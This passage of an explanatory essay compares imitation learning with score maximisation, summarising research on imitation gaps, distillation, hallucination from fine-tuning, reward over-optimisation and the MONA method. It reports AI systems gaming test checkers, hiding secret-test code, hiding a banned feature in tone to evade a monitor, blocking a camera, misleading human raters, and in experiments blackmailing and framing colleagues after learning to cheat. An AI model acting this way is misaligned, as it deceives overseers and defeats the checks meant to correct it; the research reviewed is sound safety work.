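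The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the person's and the robot's distributions from an equal mixture of the two, which keeps it finite. It too is lowest at $q = 1$. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is an exception because it stays at 0.95 once the robot drops the pile at least 5% of the time. A judge who watches one trial, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, can then identify the performer correctly at most 97.5% of the time, however often the robot fails. Total variation therefore favours neither the robot that always fails nor the useful one.

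None of these measures counts succeeding in a different way as better than failing. They compare probabilities outcome by outcome, so they treat a ten-second stack like throwing the blocks across the room, because the person never does either. A designer could instead record only whether the blocks ended up stacked. A robot that stacks slowly and drops the pile 5% of the time would then be a perfect copy, with a divergence of zero in both orders, but so would one that also swept everything else off the table. By choosing which details to ignore, the designer decides what matters about the task, much as they would when writing a reward.

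The robot should stack slowly, but its user never does, so it isn't even desirable here for the robot to do only what its user would do. Christiano saw no easy and principled way to fix this. He thought falling back on maximisation was a sensible response, and the only one that was well understood at the time.

### Copying a teacher who sees more

Christiano thought a related objection was less serious, namely that a person is never quite in the machine's situation, if only because the person has other senses. He proposed that the person operate the machine by remote control, so that the person's outputs have the same format as the machine's. The system would then learn to predict the person's choices from the machine's sensor readings, and whatever else the person could see would only make the predictions less certain.

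Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, showed that this uncertainty can be expensive. If $s$ is the full situation, which the teacher sees, and $o$ is the part that the learner observes, the best copy under the cloning loss is

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\middle|\, o\right]$$

The copy takes each action as often as the teacher does on average across all the situations that look the same to the learner. The proof groups those situations together. The learner has to behave identically in all of them, so its loss for the group depends only on the teacher's average behaviour and is lowest when the learner matches that average. This is why the copy of the driver brakes at the amber light nine times in ten.

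In the 1D-Lighthouse example, the learner starts in the middle of a corridor whose cells run from $-N$ to $N$. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The learner sees only a few cells on either side, so its best plan is to pick a direction, walk until the end of the corridor comes into view, and turn back if the goal isn't there.

The best copy instead goes left or right at random at every step until it sees an end of the corridor. It does this because half the teacher's actions in the middle of the corridor are "left" and half are "right", and the learner cannot see anything that separates the two cases. A random walk takes $d^2$ steps on average to get $d$ cells from where it started, while a walk in one direction takes $d$. If $N = 20$ and the learner sees one cell each way, the copy takes 361 steps on average to see an end,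 and the sensible plan takes 19. Both then take another 20 steps on average to reach the goal, for totals of 381 and 39.

More demonstrations don't help, because they contain the same mixture. DAgger doesn't help either. It addresses compounding error by having the teacher label the cells that the learner reaches, but half of those labels are still "left". The performance a learner loses in this way is the imitation gap, though Weihs and colleagues use the term for the underlying difference between the teacher's policy and the best copy.

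In the second example, imitation does harm. An agent faces four doors. The first needs a ten-symbol code, which is always the same, and gives a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The learner doesn't know, so its best policy is to learn the code. The closest it can come to copying the teacher is to open one of the three unlocked doors at random, which loses two-thirds of a point on average. Reinforcement learning may not correct this afterwards, because the learner would have to abandon what it had copied and then find the one correct code out of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ by chance. In the experiments, imitation alone earned −0.59, combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning earned −0.17, and reinforcement learning alone earned 0.

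Weihs and colleagues proposed imitating only where imitation can work. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second policy purely by imitation and measures the divergence $d$ between its action probabilities and the teacher's in each situation. The imitation loss gets a weight of $e^{-\alpha d}$, where the developer chooses $\alpha$, and the reinforcement learning loss gets the remaining weight. ADVISOR earned a reward of 1 on the doors, the highest expected reward for an agent that doesn't know which door is lucky.

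The corridor and the doors are toy problems built to show the effect, but the gap also appeared in realistic simulations of homes. When the task was to find a type of object, imitation succeeded in 13.6% of trials, reinforcement learning in 31.6% and ADVISOR in 29.9%. When the agent was given the coordinates of its destination, the figures were 76.7%, 79.0% and 88.2%. Imitation came much closer to reinforcement learning in the second task, which fits the theory, since a teacher that knows the way has less of an advantage over a learner that knows where it is going.

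In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, the experimenters also varied how far the teacher and learner could see. The learner did almost as well as possible when it copied a teacher that could see equally far. It did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther, although the largest differences in sight didn't always give the worst results. This suggests that copying a teacher that performs better can make a learner perform worse.

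### Small models and strong reasoners

A similar question arises when developers train a small language model on the written reasoning of a larger one. This is a form of distillation, which means training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs. The developers use ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, compared different teachers for the same students. They took 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and fine-tuned ten students with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. One comparison set long solutions, in which the teacher reflects on its own steps, against short ones. Another set a teacher with 72 billion parameters against a teacher with 3 billion. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, shown here for five students from the Qwen2.5 family:

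| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Small students did worse when trained on long solutions than on short ones, while large students did better. The Llama students showed the same pattern, and the change again came between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The teacher's size had a weaker effect, which disappeared or reversed by 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap.

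A language model's limitation is less absolute than the robot's, because the model can in principle produce any text. It probably struggles to produce a long argument without making a mistake, and a long solution also gives errors more room to compound. The student's knowledge of the subject seems to matter as well as its size, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size. The experimenters also found that the words training had made more likely were mostly expressions of style, such as "wait" and "but". A student could learn to use these signs of careful reasoning without being able to do the reasoning.

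The proposed remedy, Mix Distillation, combines one part long solutions with four parts short ones. The 3-billion-parameter student trained on this mix averaged 45.9 across the tests, against 43.4 with short solutions only and 40.3 with long solutions only. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportions gave 45.8. The 2.5-point lead over short solutions is less reliable than it looks, because the average gives equal weight to tests of very different sizes. The AMC 2023 competition has only 40 problems. The student trained on the mix solved three more of them than the student trained only on short solutions, which accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 points.

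Later work has cast more doubt on these comparisons. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran the Qwen experiments with the original code and data. They also measured the student's score before distillation, which the original study had not done. In most cases both kinds of teacher had lowered the student's score, so the original study was largely comparing how much harm each kind did.

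Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, had found similar damage when they fine-tuned small Qwen students on 5,383 long solutions to MATH problems. The average score over seven tests fell from 27.9 to 19.2 for the 0.5-billion-parameter student, from 44.4 to 33.7 for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, and from 50.4 to 43.7 for the 3-billion-parameter student.

Wu and colleagues also looked for the point in a solution where copying stops being useful. After each step of the teacher's solution, they had the student finish the problem many times and counted how often it got the right answer. The success rate tended to rise over the first few steps and then drop sharply, because the teacher's approach eventually became too hard for the student to continue. When they cut the solutions at that point and had the student complete them, keeping only completions with the right answer,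 the three students scored 28.1, 44.6 and 51.5. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from avoiding the damage done by copying the teacher past that point.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also questioned the evidence for Mix Distillation. The original mixed-data runs used batches ten times as large for the same number of passes through the data, so they updated the student's parameters a tenth as many times. A 7-billion-parameter student trained with the larger batches on the large teacher's solutions alone did as well as or better than the same student trained on the mixture, because fewer updates left more of its original ability intact. This check covered only one student and the mixture of large and small teachers, so it doesn't show that mixing long and short solutions has no effect. But the gain from 40.3 to 45.9 can't be credited to the mixture without a similar check.

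To find out whether the gap matters when distillation does help, they used 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were, on average, at least 30 percentage points ahead of the students. They counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew. Leaving out tasks on which distillation didn't reliably help, they found this pattern in 8 of 11 tasks when they compared a large teacher with a smaller one, but in only 2 of 10 when they compared long solutions with short ones. The differences were small when averaged over all 15 tasks and four student sizes. Long solutions gave 69.1% accuracy and short ones 68.1%, while the large teacher gave 68.0% and the smaller one 67.5%.

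When one teacher was much better than the other, its students usually matched or beat the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions. In a task about closing brackets, the larger teacher solved 90 training examples and the smaller one 49. Their students' scores differed by an average of 18.5 percentage points, but by only 3.25 when both groups trained on the same problems. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the result for any one task is weak evidence.

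The gap is real under controlled conditions, but it isn't a general reason to prefer weak teachers. Researchers still treat it as a problem to solve. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) takes the gap as its starting point and reformats teachers' solutions for small students, while *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that even a little long-solution data can sharply degrade a small student. The more dependable lesson is that a student should be compared with the same model before training, because one imitation can outperform another and still do worse than the untrained model.

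### Facts the learner does not have

A demonstrator can also know more than the learner, and Leo Gao's 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* traced a failure of cloning to this gap. The averaging result explains how the gap could lead a model to make up facts. Suppose a training question asks where Benedict is located, and the demonstrator writes "Hubbard County". A model without this fact can't tell which place a knowledgeable person would name, so the best copy spreads its probability over plausible places and states one of them as confidently as the demonstrator would. The mixture doesn't include "I don't know", because the demonstrator knew the answer.

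The question about Benedict comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. The researchers first estimated which facts the model already had. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 170 answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

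The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped then, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the harm was large. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. Over the same interval, its accuracy on facts it had answered reliably before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained only on reliably known facts scored 40.5% and then 40.0%.

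Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If half the set is known and the model has learned only that half, the equation predicts 40.6%. Once the model has also learned the unknown half, the prediction falls to 36.4%. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation. The harm also spread to types of question absent from the training set, though it was smaller there.

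However, accuracy only indirectly measures how much a model makes up. The model may have learned to guess, but long training on unfamiliar facts may also have overwritten old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues that suggests another possible cause. After a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so some wrong answers may be new facts appearing in the wrong context.

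*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) provides more direct evidence that models copy a way of answering. It found that a model's invented answers tend to resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. A model trained to give specific answers to those examples also gives specific answers to other unfamiliar questions, but it can learn to say "I don't know" if the examples teach that instead.

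Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on a set of questions and answers in which half the facts were unknown to it. With the original answers, the model attempted every test question and got 43.0% right at the early stopping point and 38.8% right after full training. When they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", the model attempted 58.7% of the test questions at the early stopping point and 55.6% after full training, and it got 61.8% of the attempted questions right both times. After full training, the replacement had reduced right answers from 39% to 34% of all questions, and wrong answers from 61% to 21%.

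Leaving out the unknown facts also prevented most of the damage. A model trained on facts it sometimes got right scored 43.6%, three points more than one trained on facts it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues say that the developers of Llama 3 chose fine-tuning examples to fit what the model had learned in pretraining. Their own study covered one model and short factual answers, so the figures may not carry over to longer writing or to other models.

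In tasks with many steps, stopping is the counterpart of saying "I don't know". Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that must act in a new environment. It has full demonstrations from the old environment, but only a record of the situations the expert met in the new one, without the expert's actions. For example, a car might have steering data from one city and only dashcam footage from another.

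Usually several policies fit the old demonstrations equally well. The learner follows one of them and uses some of the others as checks. It stops as soon as any of the checking policies would act differently, because the demonstrations no longer determine what the expert would do. Goel and colleagues proved that a small number of checking policies is enough, however long the task is. If the learner may miss the right moment to stop in 5% of the recorded runs, 20 suffice. They also proved that the learner rarely stops in the old environment, and that in the new one it does little worse than the expert up to the moment it stops. Without the first guarantee, a learner could satisfy the second by always stopping, which would be useless.

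When the learner cannot match the demonstrations exactly (misspecification), Goel and colleagues penalise disagreement with them instead of requiring an exact fit. The guarantee weakens gradually as the best available fit gets worse. Stopping can prevent a bad copy from continuing, but it can't supply a method that no demonstration contains, such as the robot's slow stack.

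## What goes wrong when a system maximises a score?

A system that maximises a score keeps whatever scores well, so it could find the robot's slow stack, but it also keeps whatever the score overrates. As a developer selects more strongly on an imperfect score, the highest-scoring behaviour can depend more and more on the score's errors, until the results people wanted stop improving or get worse. The score may omit something people want, or the system may trick the program that checks its work or mislead the person who rates it. If a person rates each action without waiting for its results, omissions from the score do less damage and schemes that need several steps no longer raise the score. A single action that fools the rater still scores well, and a more capable system is more likely to find one.

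### How selection finds errors

Designers can rarely score exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, a score that stands in for it. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the simplest way this happens, in which the proxy equals the true value plus an unrelated error.

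Suppose a system writes several answers to a question and submits the one with the highest score. The true values and the errors each follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. An answer can score 4 by having a true value of 4 and no error, or a true value of 2 and an error of 2. The even split is about 55 times as likely, because it takes two fairly unusual events instead of one extremely unusual one. On average, half of any score is error. In general,

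$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value} \mid \text{score} = x] = x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The errors average zero over all answers, but the highest-scoring answers tend to be overrated. In this case, a higher score still always means a higher expected value, so this kind of error wastes effort without doing harm.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for 999 answers in 1,000, but the remaining one has a flaw that the grader misses. It scores 10 and has a true value of −5. The table gives the winner's average score and true value in both cases:

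| Answers to choose from | Bell-curve error: score | Bell-curve error: true value | Rare flaw: score | Rare flaw: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.51 | −1.97 |

A batch of 10 answers has a 1% chance of containing a flawed one, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Whenever a batch contains a flawed answer, that answer scores highest and the system selects it. A developer who watched only the score would see it rise fastest as the batch grew from 100 to 1,000 answers, just as the true value collapsed. Reading 100 random answers probably wouldn't help, since nine times in ten none would have the flaw.

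### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the system maximises the reward model's score. Because human comparisons are expensive, the experimenters replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and tracked the "gold" score, which is the score the large reward model gave the language model's answers.

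The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model to the optimised one, KL(optimised ‖ initial). Two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The first formula is for picking the best of $n$ answers, as in the example above, and the second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ reflects how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at the start, and $\beta$ how quickly that benefit shrinks. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

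Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. Training a proxy on more comparisons also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 gave almost no improvement. The experimenters thought the decline came mainly from answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping.

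One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the proxy on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score if the coefficients stayed the same from round to round, but they did not test this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline.

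The 2022 curves left open how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified model:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the initial model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. With no information about the others, the system can do no better than pick the best answer among those compared, and the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve improves only as $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. Doubling the gain that the data can support therefore requires raising $M$ to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand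 to a trillion.

The simplified model assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, which makes learning harder than it really is. Even so, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. A developer should therefore let the system move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, because moving any further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

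All three studies used a model as the judge, so they leave out any difference between the answers people pick and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work.

### Omissions, gaming and influence

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 example in which a boat in a computer game circled and hit the same target again and again. The score correctly counted hits but omitted everything else the designers wanted from the boat.

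When a system games a checker, the score no longer measures the quality of the work. For example, a program can pass by exiting before the tests run, whether or not its code works. A system can also mislead a human rater into giving bad work high marks by making it look good.

In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano considers whether it would help to rate actions instead of outcomes. A person would review a small fraction of proposed actions before the system takes them, and the system would always choose the action that would get the highest approval if reviewed. An instructor in the passenger seat could then mark down a manoeuvre that would terrify a cyclist, even if nobody had thought to write a rule about cyclists. This covers what the rules leave out, as long as the instructor notices or foresees the problem.

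Rating individual actions also prevents some gaming of the score. A system gains nothing by disabling a sensor today to score more tomorrow, unless the rater approves of disabling the sensor. But the system can still use a trick to get a high mark for a single action.

The problem of the system influencing its rater remains in full. Christiano's examples are an action designed to make the rater misunderstand it, an argument that exploits human weaknesses and, in the extreme case, an action that takes over the rater's computer as soon as the rater looks at it. He thought these problems were easier to handle than a search through all possible outcomes. The rater could have other AI systems point out misunderstandings, or listen to two systems argue for rival proposals. Christiano did not consider the remaining danger a deal-breaker, but he would have preferred a system that didn't use its ingenuity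 to exploit its users.

Christiano also expected mistakes in approval to do less damage than mistakes in a goal. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines an apathetic rater who only skims proposals. The resulting system would be half-hearted instead of energetically pursuing the wrong goal, and someone would soon notice.

### Short-horizon approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step $t$, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose the action that maximises these quantities:

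$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with $A_t$, a rater's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The rater must judge whether the plan looks good before seeing how it turns out. A system trained this way can still follow long plans, but only plans that made sense to the rater at each step.

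In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. A training method called MONA used the same rewards but did not credit the test-writing step for the later success of the code. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a hidden set of thorough tests.

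In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The experimenters arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hid nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt, then used the tone to decide. Its performance fell sharply when the experimenters changed only the nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect it.

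In a small grid game that allowed longer plans, the system had to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. A system with a long planning horizon learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that it could score with both. A system trained with MONA pushed in one block.

MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, and a chatbot can still flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the system still has an incentive to convince the rater that an action will turn out well. They also found that the protection disappears if approval depends on results. When they had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as approval, the system learned to signal the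 applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary.

MONA can also miss good strategies that no rater would recognise in advance. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant, and a system trained with MONA would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would try better monitoring first.

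### Gaming the checker in 2025 and 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated so often (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a method the task disallowed. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

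The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, although it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects the rate. The evaluation doesn't show where the habit came from. Reinforcement learning with checkers that a model can trick is an obvious candidate, since it rewards a successful trick as much as a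 correct solution. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a different evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the scorer worked.

Learning to game a checker can also change behaviour unrelated to the checker. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking in production training. Jose and Stastny report in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that the models in that study learned to exploit coding tasks and then misbehaved much more widely. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

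Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail, and hinted in the instructions at ways to cheat, such as exiting before the tests ran or writing the expected outputs directly into the program. They then tested the model in situations unrelated to coding tests. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect its misbehaviour. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking trading rules. Misbehaviour increased at the point in training when the model began to cheat, and there was no such increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Because the set-up almost forces the model to cheat, the experiment provides evidence about the effects of cheating but not about how often it arises.

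When Jose and Stastny trained the model on a version of the same tasks with a better checker that closed the loopholes, it didn't learn to cheat or to misbehave more widely. However, developers can only close the loopholes they know about.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, allows the cheating but tries to stop it from spreading to other behaviour. Developers tell the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but in these experiments it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found this the most reliable remedy they tried. In 2026, Golechha and colleagues tried to replicate the result and found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, so it may depend on the model or the set-up.

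Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to endorse the idea when questioned, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model trained without the documents. Among the runs in which the model learned to cheat, the five without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, and the four with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

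Developers can also penalise cheating when they detect it, but the system may learn to avoid detection instead. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a system trained to make money that starts sending out malicious software. After being penalised by a scanner, the system learns to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Their loan experiment shows that a penalty can fail to stop gaming, but not that the penalty caused the concealment. The model avoided the monitor's penalty and went on using nationality, but it also concealed this in a run where they had accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward. For a similar reason, METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids training against a model's written reasoning, since such training could push the model to hide its intentions.

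### Persuading the rater

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They first trained models with 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers, then applied RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The experimenters hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not tell the judges whether the work came from a model before or after RLHF.

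| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy. The last two columns cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they don't reflect a change in which questions the models could answer. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. In programming, the models were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, and they produced programs that were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.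 When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) identifies serious problems in the code behind the story task. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models received no story, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, but their paper doesn't mention this limit.

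Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, with no sign that it was exploiting the reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the original model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the reward hacking.

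They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. The results still support a narrower claim than the original, that people approved more wrong answers after a model had trained on a reward that couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The study is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where a model can usually also raise its score by being correct.

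### Why the danger grows with ability

In the numerical example, a system that considers 10 answers finds the flawed one 1% of the time. A more capable system may be able to consider 1,000 answers and work out what the grader misses. If working this out raises its rate of flawed answers from one in a thousand to one in ten, 10 attempts will include at least one flawed answer 65% of the time.

Size alone doesn't have this effect. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that were.

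This is why Christiano thought that maximising approval suited weak systems and mimicry suited strong ones. But whether a system is weak depends on the rater. Wen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models misled people who had three minutes and no way to check every claim. With more time, or with help from other AI systems, the same people might not have been misled.

A capable system may also make its failures harder to see. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade the monitoring.

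## Does a system that copies people inherit their safety?

A perfect copy of a person would be about as dangerous as the person, given the same powers. A simple argument for the safety of copying is that people have never wiped out humanity and very few would want to, so an advanced copier probably wouldn't either. Critics reply that a copier could contain a planning process with a different goal, and that a copy can be accurate on average and still make rare, disastrous mistakes. One proposed imitator asks for help whenever plausible models of the person make different predictions. Its proof about rare disasters assumes that one of the models is exactly right, and the imitator may have to ask a great many questions. The safety of a copy also depends on the examples it learns from. Language models trained on bad examples in one narrow subject also misbehaved in many others.

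### The argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider one outcome, in which a system gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows its extinction. Their argument has three steps:

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction.
2. An advanced system trained to imitate people will probably do it well, so its behaviour will be hard to tell from a person's.
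3. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to tell from a person, so an advanced imitator probably won't do this.

Cohen and Hutter put the burden of proof on anyone who doubts that a system trained to copy people inherits their safety, because training pushes the system towards a safe target. They see a much larger risk in reinforcement learners that plan over long periods, since developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than to act like people. They want regulators to restrict such planners without burdening imitators.

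Most current chatbots fall between mimicry and maximisation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as reinforcement learners whose training keeps them close to a purely predictive model. The safety argument for mimicry applies to that predictive model, not to the finished chatbot.

The fact that nobody has taken control of humanity is weaker evidence for the first step than it looks, because nobody has been able to. History is therefore little guide to what people would do with that ability. The claim that few people would accept extinction is about motives and seems much more secure. The rest of the argument relies on the copy having roughly human powers, which may not last. Developers can run a copy faster than any person thinks, and run many at once. Christiano's iterated amplification goes further, because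 the system imitates a person who already has help from AI. There is no long record of how people behave with that much help.

The argument also leaves out lesser harms, which people do commit. Suppose people would agree to help with a serious fraud once in every million requests. A perfect copy of them, answering 100 million requests a day, would help with about 100 frauds a day.

### Goals inside the copy

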